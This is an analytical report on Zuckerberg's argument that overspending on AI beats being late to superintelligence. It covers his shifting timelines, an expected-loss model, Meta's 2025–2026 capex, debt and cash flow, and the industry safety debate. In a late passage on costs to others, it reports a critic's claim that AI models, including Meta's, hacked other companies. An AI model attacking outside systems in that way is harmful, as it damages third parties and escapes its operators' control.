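# Zuckerberg on misspending hundreds of billions rather than being late to superintelligence

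## What Zuckerberg said, and when he expected superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg is the founder and chief executive of Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In an interview published on 18 September 2025, he said it was "quite possible" that investment in artificial intelligence had become a bubble, meaning that spending had exceeded near-term returns by so much that prices would collapse and many firms would fail. He said Meta should keep building fast anyway. In his view, misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be bad, but building too slowly would be a bigger risk if superintelligence came early.

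Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Companies that pursue it need compute, the processing capacity to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. They record purchases of compute as capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply. Zuckerberg's argument is about how much capex to commit before anyone knows when superintelligence will arrive.

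Alex Heath, a technology journalist formerly of The Verge, interviewed Zuckerberg as he was starting a podcast called Access with Ellis Hamburger. Heath's newsletter, Sources, lists the conversation as part of the premiere episode. *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025) covers Meta's smart glasses and, in the second half, its AI strategy.

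That strategy was only a few months old. In April 2025 Meta released the first models of Llama 4, its newest generation of language models, and they were poorly received. That month, in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Zuckerberg that one of them, Maverick, was 35th on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Zuckerberg answered that many such benchmarks were easy to game and said he was "pretty happy" with the release. But by September he was telling Heath that Meta had not been on course to reach the frontier, the level of the best models available, so he had decided to "take a step back and build a new lab", according to Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*.

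Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang to lead the new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, through a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI, the training-data supplier Wang had founded. Fortune (2025) reported that in an internal memo at the end of June, Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When Heath visited, the core group of a couple of dozen people sat beside Zuckerberg's desk, behind doors that needed a special badge.

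Zuckerberg had recently said, at a White House dinner for technology executives on 4 September 2025, that Meta would invest "at least $600 billion" in the United States through 2028. A live microphone then caught him apologising to President Donald Trump: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Smith (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’* that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, later described the figure as "the total envelope" of the company's US investment plans, including business operations. The figure also covers new hires, according to Lazarus (2025) in *It’s not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*.

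It is better to compare the "couple of hundred billion" with Meta's capex at the time than with the $600 billion, which is not an AI budget and so can't be used to calculate the share of AI spending that Zuckerberg was prepared to lose. In May 2025, in Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, he put Meta's capex at $65 billion to $70 billion a year. At that rate, $200 billion was about three years of capex.

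### The passage, clause by clause

Fortune printed the key passage twice, in transcriptions that differ by a few words. Smith's version has "value creation and history", while Lazarus's has "value creation in history", which is surely what Zuckerberg said. The differences don't affect the argument.

Zuckerberg began by conceding that "if we end up misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars," that would be "very unfortunate obviously". He did not specify what he meant by misspending, which could mean finishing data centres years before anyone needs them, buying chips that go out of date while they sit unused, or betting on the wrong technology altogether. He gave the sum as a round number in a conditional sentence, not as an estimate of Meta's likely loss.

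Zuckerberg then compared the two mistakes, saying, "I actually think the risk is higher on the other side." He gave no probability for either, so "risk" has to cover both how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be, and a listener cannot tell which factor contributes more to his judgment.

Zuckerberg gave the example of a firm that builds on the assumption that superintelligence will take five years, when it turns out to be possible in three. Such a firm is "just out of position", he said, on what he expects to be the most important technology in history. It lacks the computing capacity to compete, and if it discovers its mistake in the third year, it can't correct it that year. Zuckerberg had explained to Patel in April why adding capacity is slow. A gigawatt cluster, a group of computers that draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, requires a stable new generation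 of Nvidia chips, networking, a building, permits and a source of energy, and each of these takes time.

Zuckerberg's three-year and five-year timelines are hypothetical. The sentence starts with "if", the firm is an unspecified "you", and superintelligence is only "possible" in three years, which is weaker than saying it will arrive by then. He does not predict superintelligence by September 2028 in this passage, and he could have made the same point using four and six years.

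*Zuckerberg*, Molla's report for the news site Sherwood, quotes him as saying that the risk, "at least for a company like Meta", was "probably in not being aggressive enough". He saw an "open question" about how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep raising money, partly because of economic conditions outside their control. But he did not think Meta's survival depended on AI's success, Lazarus reported. His remark is therefore about one company with a very profitable advertising business, and it does not support a start-up spending its investors' money on the same scale.

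The headlines left out much of this. Molla's described Zuckerberg as finding the misspending "worth it to achieve superintelligence", which implies that the lost money would buy superintelligence. He had compared two mistakes, and in the one where Meta misspends the money, superintelligence does not arrive in time to justify it. Lazarus's headline joined "collapse" to "definitely a possibility", although Zuckerberg had used "collapse" in the clause "maybe there is no collapse". The combination is still fair to his meaning, because he had railways and fibre-optic cable in mind and did think a crash could come. Neither headline included the "if" or the two dates, and a reader who later saw "three years" second-hand could easily take it for a forecast.

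### What he said about dates elsewhere

For what Zuckerberg actually expected, his other statements from 2025 are more informative, though they do not all point the same way.

The earliest of these statements is also the most cautious. In April, Patel asked Zuckerberg about the intelligence explosion, the idea that once AI can do software engineering and AI research, it will improve itself fast enough to make years of progress in weeks or months. Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling" and guessed that within 12 to 18 months, AI would write most of the code that went into Meta's work on Llama. He meant a system that goes beyond autocomplete and can take a goal, run tests, find problems and write better code than "the average very good person on the team".

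But he doubted that the rest would follow quickly. He cited the time it takes to build data centres, and described a project on Meta's advertising team to automate experiments on how the company ranks ads. The team found that it already had more good ideas than it could test, because each test needs hundreds of thousands or millions of users for a meaningful result, and compute is limited. Extra ideas from an AI don't help until they are better than the best human ideas already in the queue. On whether AI would reach the point, in "five or 10 years", where no group of people could match its hypotheses, he said, "I don't know, maybe." That is much longer than three years, and for a much narrower skill than superintelligence.

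A month later, on stage with Stripe's co-founder John Collison, he leaned instead toward faster progress. He said that building AI into every company's workflows would probably take five to ten years, but that in his experience things had kept happening sooner than Meta expected, and the more ambitious guesses had been more accurate.

In a July 2025 interview with Jessica Lessin, the founder of The Information, Zuckerberg described an industry debate over whether superintelligence was three, five or seven years away. "I don't think anyone knows the answer," he said, in the transcript published in *Inside Zuckerberg’s AI Playbook* (Lessin, 2025). He said Meta should nevertheless "bet and act as if" it would be ready in the next two to three years, because he believed there was "a shot at that". The technology writer M.G. Siegler took this to mean that Zuckerberg was more bullish than the people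 having the debate. Meta's plan was more bullish, but it is less clear that Zuckerberg's belief was, since a person can think an outcome has a one-in-five chance and still say there is a shot at it.

In July, Zuckerberg was planning for superintelligence in two to three years. By that timeline, the company in his September statement, which assumes five years, would be late, and he did not want Meta to be that company.

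At the end of July he published a short memo, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he wrote that the rest of the decade seemed "likely to be the decisive period" in determining whether superintelligence became a tool for individuals or a replacement for large parts of society. He gave no year for its arrival, though the line is sometimes quoted as a timeline and is consistent with superintelligence by about 2030.

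Zuckerberg spoke most plainly to investors on Meta's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025. He said that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and "others in five or seven", and that Meta would build capacity early "so that we're prepared for the most optimistic cases" (quoted in CTech's *Zuckerberg*, a report on the call). This implies that the most optimistic case may not be the most likely one. Zuckerberg chose the early date as a planning assumption because of what he thought would happen if Meta missed it.

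He offered some evidence that the early date was realistic. In July he told Lessin that Meta was seeing "early glimpses of self-improvement with the models", and that this put superintelligence "in sight". In the memo he called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable", as SiliconANGLE reported in *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025). In September he explained the glimpses to Heath. A team at Facebook had used a version of Llama 4 to build an autonomous agent that could improve parts of the Facebook algorithm. He said some of its changes were the kind that would get a mid-level engineer promoted, though they were "still a low percentage" of all the improvements Meta was making to Facebook and Instagram.

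The Facebook agent is respectable engineering but rather weak evidence for the conclusion. In the process that worries or excites people, a model helps build a better model, which then helps build an even better one. The agent improved a product but did not make Llama 4 more capable, so nothing compounded. Zuckerberg expected the share of such work to grow, which is plausible, but one example at a low percentage gives little indication of whether superintelligence is three years away or seven.

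### How the expectations have fared

The first real sign of slower progress came from Zuckerberg himself, who told employees at an internal town hall on 2 July 2026 that the development of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months. Reuters heard a recording of his remarks, which Paul and Rozen reported in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. In May, Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to teams focused on AI, partly because it expected AI-assisted work to make the company more efficient. Zuckerberg said the bets behind the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet" and that executives had misjudged the timing of the changes.

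When Meta's leaders planned the restructuring in January and February 2026, Zuckerberg recalled, his top people were worried "that we weren't going to move fast enough to adapt". They were also very optimistic about tools such as Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic. They reasoned much as he had with Heath in September, acting on the early date because being late looked like the bigger danger. This time the early date was wrong, and the mistake hurt staff and morale as well as the budget. It shows that moving too soon is a real risk at Meta, and it is at least one exception to the pattern he described in May 2025, of things always happening sooner than planned. One misjudged reorganisation does not refute his September argument about data centres, where the stakes and the lead times are different.

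At the same town hall, he still gave a near-term forecast, saying that Meta would begin to see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, or between early October 2026 and early January 2027.

In August 2026 he returned to superintelligence in a 6,500-word essay, now focusing on who would control it rather than when it would arrive. He wanted to distribute it widely and "give every person the ability to direct it" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund*, 2026). The closest thing to a date in Chan and Ortutay's account, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026), is the sentence "Everyone will soon have invention superpowers." In response to the essay, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked why Meta thought anyone could control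 something far more capable than people. Platformer, a technology newsletter, accused Zuckerberg of misunderstanding the technology he was building.

Heath interviewed him again in September 2026, a year after the Access episode. Zuckerberg was blunter about Llama 4 this time, conceding that at its launch "we were off the trajectory that we needed to be on". He said he had wrongly assumed that scaling up language models would resemble Meta's other work in machine learning. He would not commit to Meta's next large model reaching the frontier, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. By contrast, in the summer of 2025 he was planning as if superintelligence might be two years off.

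Superintelligence, defined here as AI that beats people at nearly all intellectual work, had not arrived by December 2026, though AI had advanced quickly outside Meta. In May, Anthropic warned that its model Mythos had rapidly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted the full version to a small group of trusted partners, Jon Keegan reported for Sherwood. But finding software flaws is one skill among many, and the agents Meta had counted on for everyday work were still behind Zuckerberg's expectations in July, according to an account reported by Paul and Rozen.

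The deadlines for only two of Zuckerberg's expectations have fully passed. He hoped that agents would speed up in the first half of 2026, and by his own account they did not. He also guessed that AI would be writing most of the code for Meta's model research sometime between April and October 2026, which is harder to judge without a figure for that code. Meta's executives were "super optimistic" about Claude Code early in 2026, but that doesn't show how much code it writes. His promise of more significant benefits has about a month left, and because he didn't say how significance would be measured, Meta will be able to say that it kept the promise.

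The dates most important to Zuckerberg's September argument are further off. The advice to act as if superintelligence were two to three years away would put its arrival between July 2027 and July 2028. In the example he gave Heath, three years would end in September 2028 and five years in September 2030.

Even then the answer may be disputed, because Zuckerberg has never given a test for superintelligence. He told Patel that the leading labs were all trying to create "general intelligence, superintelligence, whatever you call it". In *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman (2025) calls it a vague term that usually refers to AI vastly better than humans in virtually every domain, including social skills. A critic at Tech Policy Press dismissed it as a new label for artificial general intelligence, the older name for AI with broadly human abilities.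 A model that finds thousands of security flaws but cannot be relied on for everyday office work might count as artificial general intelligence, depending on who is judging, but it would certainly not meet the definition Goldman gives. To settle the matter in 2028, someone would have to say beforehand which tasks count, whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert, and how often the system may fail.

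## Why being late could cost more than overbuilding

Meta has to decide how fast to build before it knows when superintelligence will arrive, so it could build too early or too late. Decision theorists usually compare such options by expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by probability. Zuckerberg did not present such a calculation in public, but his claim that the risk is higher "on the other side" is a comparison of this kind, and it depends on assumptions he did not state.

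### The break-even rule

Let W be what Meta loses if it builds capacity before it needs it, after subtracting what it can reuse or sell. Let L be what Meta loses if superintelligence arrives and Meta lacks the capacity to compete. Let p be the chance that superintelligence arrives early, and q the chance that, if it does, the extra capacity keeps Meta competitive.

If Meta builds for the late date, it loses L when superintelligence comes early and nothing when it comes late. Its expected loss is pL, where p is the probability that superintelligence comes early.

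If Meta builds for the early date, it faces three possible outcomes:

- Superintelligence comes late, with probability 1 − p, and Meta loses W.
- Superintelligence comes early and the capacity keeps Meta in position, with probability pq, and Meta loses nothing.
- Superintelligence comes early and Meta falls behind anyway, with probability p(1 − q). Meta then loses W and L together, because it paid for the capacity and still missed out.

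The expected loss is (1 − p)W + p(1 − q)(W + L), which simplifies to (1 − pq)W + p(1 − q)L. Building early is the better choice when this is less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − q)L from both sides leaves (1 − pq)W < pqL, and rearranging gives the rule:

pq > W / (W + L)

The figures below are illustrative, not Zuckerberg's, though $200 billion matches his "couple of hundred billion". The last column gives the break-even probability. If the chance of early superintelligence is higher than that, Meta should build early.

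| Case | W | L | q | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200bn | $1,000bn | 1 | 17% |
| Meta recovers half its outlay | $100bn | $1,000bn | 1 | 9% |
| Lateness costs no more than overbuilding | $200bn | $200bn | 1 | 50% |
| Extra capacity works only half the time | $200bn | $1,000bn | 0.5 | 33% |

In the starting case, a one-in-five chance of early superintelligence is enough to justify building for it. Zuckerberg could therefore plan for superintelligence in two or three years without thinking it likely to arrive that soon.

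The break-even probability in the table also depends heavily on L, the hardest number to estimate. If L were $10 trillion, the break-even probability would drop to 2%, and Meta could justify nearly any outlay on a remote chance. If L were $200 billion and q were 0.5, p would have to exceed 100%, so building early could never come out ahead. Meta's operating income was $20.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and at that rate it would take about 12 years to earn $1,000 billion.

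### What Meta could do with spare capacity

Zuckerberg gave his fullest account of the cost of overbuilding six weeks after the Access interview, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He told investors that if superintelligence took longer than hoped, Meta would use the extra compute to improve its core business, the recommendation and advertising systems behind Facebook and Instagram. It could also sell compute to outsiders, who were asking for it "almost every week". In the very worst case, Meta would have "prebuilt for a couple of years". It would take "some loss and depreciation" and slow new construction while it grew into the capacity it already had.

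On this account, W is well below the sum spent. Suppose $200 billion of equipment lasts five years and stands idle for two. Meta loses about $80 billion, and the break-even probability falls to about 7%. The two idle years fit Zuckerberg's example, in which the firm's guess is off by two years. This estimate would not hold if the delay were ten years or if a change in technology made the chips unsuitable.

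He had some evidence that the core business could make use of more compute. He described it as running in a "compute-starved state" because Meta was diverting so much to AI research. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, reported on the same call that a new ad-ranking model using more compute and data had raised conversions (purchases or other actions an advertiser wants) on Instagram by more than 2% in testing. If that gain carried over to all of Meta's advertising revenue, which was $50.1 billion a quarter at the time, it would add roughly $1 billion each quarter. That is a very good return on one model, but Meta would need many such gains to earn back $200 billion, and the later ones are likely to be smaller.

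Selling spare compute to outsiders is the weaker part of the plan. The outside demand Zuckerberg cited came during a boom. If superintelligence arrived late, the other companies that built for an early date would also have spare compute to sell, and the price would fall just when Meta needed a buyer. Using the capacity in-house is safer, because advertisers' demand for better-targeted ads does not depend on when superintelligence arrives.

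### Whether a latecomer can catch up

L is large if the first firms to reach superintelligence can shut everyone else out. Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang discussed that question with John Collison in October 2026, in a chapter of *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) titled "Why AI won't be winner-take-all". According to *Ставка у $100 млрд* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the conversation, one reason is distillation, in which developers cheaply spread a large model's abilities by training a smaller model on its outputs. Labs also have different goals, since most are automating office work while Meta is building a personal assistant. And no lab keeps up a perfect pace, so its rivals close the gap whenever it stalls.

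Zuckerberg had already made part of this case in August 2026, when he wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that innovations in AI are "quickly copied and absorbed within months". Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make copying easier because a firm that has fallen behind can start from one. He evidently thought the gap between countries was short too, because he warned that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead.

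If a laggard is only months behind, L looks much smaller than the loss of "the most important technology" in history. Zuckerberg answers in the same essay that people always want the most advanced model, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". That is plausible for a company selling subscriptions to programmers, who can switch in an afternoon, but less obviously true of Meta, which already reaches billions of people through its apps and could offer them a slightly older model.

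Meta's recovery suggests that a company can catch up after being late with models, but it is little evidence about a company that is late with data-centre capacity, which was the mistake Zuckerberg had warned about. Eighteen months after Llama 4, Meta released models that Zuckerberg described as frontier models. "They caught up way faster than I thought," the entrepreneur Bill Nguyen told Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*. Nguyen also cited Meta's massive investment in data centres, and Meta had kept building capacity while its models were late.

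Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the AI market to fall somewhere between a monopoly and an open field. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he compared it to cloud computing, where the cost of entry is so high that only three or four companies compete, and their profits are neither astronomical nor zero. In such a market Meta would have to be among the few firms that get in, but not necessarily the first. L could still be very large for a fifth or sixth entrant.

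In August, Zuckerberg described one way L could be much larger. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he wrote in Meta's essay, any lab that does not give them substantial compute to do so "will inherently fall behind". Such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and its owner could then have more effective compute than everyone else combined. InternetUA's summary of the October interview describes this as a fear from 2023 that has not come true. The two positions are compatible if self-improvement stays slow, but then L depends on market share, and an L of $1,000 billion looks high.

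### What compute cannot secure

The self-improvement scenario complicates the argument for overbuilding, because a lab that got 100 times as much out of each gigawatt would be far ahead of a rival with five times as many gigawatts. Extra data centres may therefore not help Meta in the scenario where being late would do the most harm, unless Meta makes the same discovery at about the same time, so a high L does not necessarily come with a high q.

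Llama 4 is the best evidence that compute is not enough. In a September 2026 interview, Zuckerberg called its aftermath the scariest moment, according to 龙's Chinese report, *扎克伯格谈Muse*. He blamed the team's structure. He had organised it like the groups behind Instagram's recommendations, with hundreds or even a thousand people working in parallel, but training a language model requires a small group working closely together. In the same interview, he said Meta could "brute-force" artificial general intelligence with a big enough cluster, which is hard to reconcile with his experience with Llama 4.

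Wang had reached a similar conclusion. After a 44-minute call with Zuckerberg in April 2025, Wang sent him a memo. Zuckerberg recalled to Collison that its first principle was that "talent density is the thing that matters". Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that the second principle was a willingness to start from scratch.

Compute helps a lab hire. In *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*, Siegler quotes Zuckerberg as saying that recruits now ask for "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs", the chips labs use to train models. By that account, compute raises q indirectly by attracting the people who know how to use it.

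But each addition of compute improves a model less than the one before. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that returns to training compute are roughly logarithmic, so a lab must multiply its compute for each equal improvement. In his example, a lab that raises training from 50% to 70% of its compute, at a cost of $20 billion, gets a model only about 1.4 times as large. He thought the lab might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers.

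This exposes a simplification in the rule, which assumes that Meta is certain to lose its place without the extra capacity. Suppose instead that Meta has a 50% chance of keeping up with the data centres it would have built anyway, and that the extra capacity raises this to 80%. With W at $200 billion and L at $1,000 billion, the break-even probability is then about 43%. If Meta were certain to fail without the extra capacity, it would be 21%. The break-even probability therefore depends on how much the extra spending improves Meta's chances, and Zuckerberg has given no estimate of that.

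### When a loss ends the firm

A $200 billion loss counts the same in an expected-loss calculation whichever company bears it. But it equals about one year of Meta's sales, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and 20 years of Anthropic's, at its revenue of about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026.

Amodei explained the consequences of this in the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which Fortune (2026) reported in February. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Since a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, Anthropic would have to commit to its 2027 compute long before it knew whether the growth had held. Amodei said "no hedge on earth" could save the company if it committed to $1 trillion a year and revenue came in at $800 billion, and a growth forecast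 that was off by a single year would be enough to ruin it.

Anthropic buys less compute than its most hopeful forecast would justify. The Decoder reported that in 2025 Amodei said the company wanted to be able to pay for its compute even in a 10th-percentile scenario, one worse than nine in ten possible outcomes. Zuckerberg, by contrast, was preparing Meta for the most optimistic cases.

The rule also applies when overbuilding would bankrupt a firm, but W is larger. A bankrupt firm loses its outlay and its place in whatever comes later, so its W includes everything it would have lost by being late. With an outlay of $200 billion and an L of $1,000 billion, W becomes $1,200 billion and the break-even probability rises from 17% to 55%. In Lazarus's report, Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to keep raising money, and this calculation shows why that difference matters.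 The same forecast can therefore justify building early at Meta and holding back at a start-up.

But Meta's safety margin is limited. Wang recalled that at an executive gathering in Hawaii at the end of 2025, Li took him aside "many times" to tell him that if the new model failed, the result would be "very, very bad in financial terms". That is much worse than the "some loss and depreciation" that Zuckerberg had described to investors in October. Li was worried about a bad model rather than about reaching superintelligence late, but either could leave Meta with capacity that earned too little. Witman also quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta was going to write a cheque for "like, I don't know, like $100 billion or $200 billion". Eight months earlier, Amodei had complained, without naming anyone, that some companies committed $100 billion here and there and had not "written down the spreadsheet".

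### The value of waiting

The rule also assumes that Meta must choose once and for all. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued that this assumption is usually wrong. When a firm can't undo an investment and can learn more by delaying it, the option to wait has value. A firm that invests today gives up that option and should count its value as part of the investment's cost. A project that looks profitable on average may therefore still be worth postponing.

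Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for Meta W is $200 billion, L is $1,000 billion, p is 30% and q is 1. Building now has an expected loss of $140 billion. Suppose also that if Meta waits a year, it will learn for certain whether superintelligence is coming early and can then build only if it is, though it may start too late. If starting then gives it an 80% chance of being in time, waiting has an expected loss of $72 billion, and Meta should wait. If the chance is only 50%, the expected loss is $180 billion, and Meta should build now. The two options are equal when the chance is about 61%.

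Zuckerberg thinks no warning would come before the deadline for ordering chips and power, and the construction times that he and Amodei describe give him some support. But Meta can commit to part of a project now and decide on the rest later. On Meta's October 2025 call, Li said the company was "staging data center sites" so that it could add capacity quickly later, and making partnerships that gave it "option value". Land, permits and power connections take a long time to get and stay useful, whereas chips go out of date. By securing the slow parts early and buying the chips later, Meta can get much of the benefit of waiting with less of the delay.

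The main reply to Dixit and Pindyck is that rivals may not wait. An oil producer can leave its oil in the ground until the price improves, but a company that waits to enter a market with room for three or four firms may find it full. Amodei told Patel he doubted that a lab would gain substantially more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion worth. Amodei conceded "some gain", but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

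Moving before a rival matters more for things the rival could take and keep. If Zuckerberg is right that labs copy one another within months, a rival can't keep an idea to itself for long. But it can take chips, electricity and sites, which are in limited supply. Amodei's first reason for not ordering $10 trillion of compute was that the world could not produce that much. The argument for speed is therefore stronger for physical capacity than for AI models, and strongest for the inputs that take longest to obtain.

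### Costs that fall on others

W and L are Meta's own losses. Other companies can make the same calculation and reach the same conclusion, and their total spending may be wasteful even if none of them has made a mistake. Suppose five firms each risk $200 billion on a 20% chance of early superintelligence, with L at $1,000 billion and q at 1. That chance is above the 17% threshold, so each firm builds. If superintelligence comes late, they lose $1 trillion in total. If it comes early, much of each firm's spending will only have offset its rivals' spending, since being in position means having enough capacity relative to rivals. They might all have done better by agreeing to build more slowly, but each would then have gained by breaking the agreement.

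The same logic applies to safety, where the losses could fall on people who own no shares in any of these companies. In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for the industry to pace AI development. Zuckerberg did not join them. He said that competition and liability give AI companies enough reason to act on safety individually, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). Liability is a reasonable incentive when a court can assess the harm and the company can pay for it, but it is a poor one against a disaster whose damages would exceed everything Meta owns.

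Forlini describes the proposed slowdown as a "weakest link" problem, in which the group can go no slower than its fastest member. Yank-Jacobs (2026) argues in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Meta's models are now good enough to put pressure on other AI companies. Anthropic's strategy has been to build the best systems under the highest standards, so that rivals have to match its safeguards. If a major competitor gains ground by putting speed first, the companies that hold back for safety risk falling behind. Zuckerberg's spending gives his rivals more reason to share his fear of being late.

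Anthony Aguirre, who had asked how anyone could control such an AI, objects to Meta's goal as well as its speed. He cited at least three occasions when AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. Chan and Ortutay reported that he called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and wanted governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI and steer companies towards tools that people can control. If he is right, the early arrival of superintelligence would be a disaster for everyone, including Meta's customers, and a rule based only on W and L omits the greatest harm.

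Zuckerberg replies that the greater danger is a few people having superintelligence while everyone else goes without. He told Alex Heath in September 2026 that he was "much more worried" about that, The Next Web reported. In Meta's essay, he asked readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argued, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He reasoned the same way about hacking. He also argued that the build-out matters for safety, because Meta and like-minded companies need enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while leaving "the significant majority" of it for people's own goals. On that view, building too slowly would endanger the public as well as Meta's shareholders.

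Concentration is a serious worry, and a pause that left a few labs holding the strongest models in private would make it worse. But Zuckerberg addresses who should control superintelligence, while Aguirre had asked whether anyone could, and the essay is weak on that question. Zuckerberg argues that people will not adopt personal agents they don't trust, so once billions of people are using and scrutinising them, Meta will have solved how to make AI serve its users' interests. But people adopt plenty of products they don't fully trust, including Meta's. He also accepts that an AI engaged in improving itself is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", and relies on other AI systems and their users to keep it in check.

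Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's compute, as Yank-Jacobs points out, which makes it an odd champion of dispersed power. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit. Zuckerberg did offer one check on himself in the essay, giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, but he announced no similar power over how much compute the company builds or how much of it goes to self-improvement.

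## What Meta has spent since and what it has obtained

Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025, up from $39.2 billion the year before. When Meta (2026) announced that figure in January, it forecast $115–135 billion for 2026. It raised the forecast to $125–145 billion in April, $130–145 billion in July and $135–145 billion in October. The last two changes raised only the bottom of the range, so they rule out lower spending without indicating that Meta has decided to spend more.

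Meta's capex in the first nine months of 2026 was $85.8 billion, which leaves at least $49 billion for the fourth quarter if it keeps to its forecast, about 40% more than in the third. In the four quarters after the Access interview, from October 2025 to September 2026, it spent $108 billion. The forecast would bring that total to between $157 billion and $167 billion by the end of December. At that pace, Meta will pass $200 billion around March 2027, having spent in about 18 months the "couple of hundred billion" that Zuckerberg was prepared to see misspent.

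Meta has given no range for 2027. It was still working on the budget in October and planned to keep investing heavily in both AI and its established business, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

### Cash flow, profit and the legal bills

Meta's free cash flow, the cash its business generates after paying for capital expenditures, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to below zero a year later. The figures below are Meta's own or are calculated from them by subtraction.

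| Quarter | Revenue | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $51.2bn | $30.0bn | $19.4bn | $10.6bn |
| Q4 2025 | $59.9bn | $36.2bn | $22.1bn | $14.1bn |
| Q1 2026 | $56.3bn | $32.2bn | $19.8bn | $12.4bn |
| Q2 2026 | $60.8bn | $31.9bn | $31.1bn | $0.8bn |
| Q3 2026 | $64.6bn | $32.8bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |

Almazora (2026) reported in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* that the third-quarter shortfall was Meta's first in more than a decade. Capex caused the shortfall, rising 80% from a year earlier while cash from operations rose 9%.

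Profit fell too, mainly because of lawsuits. In July Meta (2026) reported that second-quarter operating income was down 8%, after $2.4 billion of legal charges. Without those charges it would have risen about 4%. In the third quarter operating income fell 37%, to $13.0 billion, because Meta had settled with a group of state attorneys general over the safety of young users. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the results, reported that the settlement charge was $9.89 billion and that operating income without it would have been $22.9 billion, 11% more than a year earlier.

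The effect of AI is easier to see in the operating margin, the share of revenue left after costs. Meta (2026) reported that it fell from 40% to 20%. The settlement accounts for about 15 of those 20 points. The other five reflect ordinary costs, which grew 36% while revenue grew 26%. In the second quarter, research and development spending rose 67% and made up the largest part of the increase in costs.

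The settlement will probably also make Meta miss its forecast for 2026 operating income. In January and again in July, Meta told investors to expect more than the $83.3 billion it earned in 2025. Its October forecasts for revenue and expenses imply operating income of between $76 billion and $83 billion. Without the $9.89 billion charge, Meta would comfortably beat 2025, so the lower profit is not a measure of what superintelligence is costing the company.

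But the profit figures also understate the AI spending, because a company deducts the cost of a data centre from profit gradually, over the years it expects to use it. Most of Meta's spending has yet to be deducted. In the first half of 2026 its capex was $50.9 billion, while its depreciation and amortisation, the charge for using up older assets, was $12.4 billion.

Meta has turned to lenders and shareholders to cover the gap. Its long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $80.9 billion in September 2026, just below its $82.5 billion of cash and securities. Meta bought back $26.3 billion of shares in 2025, all before October, and none in the first half of 2026. On 26 October 2026, it began selling about $35 billion of new stock. Meta announced that $22.5 billion of this would be common stock. The rest is preferred stock that later converts into common stock. BNN Bloomberg's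 *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026) describes plans for up to $60 billion more in 2027.

In September 2025, Zuckerberg questioned how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep raising money. Meta is still far safer than either, with more than $30 billion a quarter coming in from operations. But it now needs outside money to build at the speed it has chosen, and it would get worse terms in the crash he thought possible.

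### The cheque at the end of 2025

Zuckerberg described the decision behind the 2026 budget on the Cheeky Pint podcast in October 2026. He said Meta's leaders were "quite excited about the progress" of the new lab at the end of 2025. "We haven't seen the models yet," he said of that time, and Meta was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion. He said he asked Alexandr Wang whether Wang was sure it would work.

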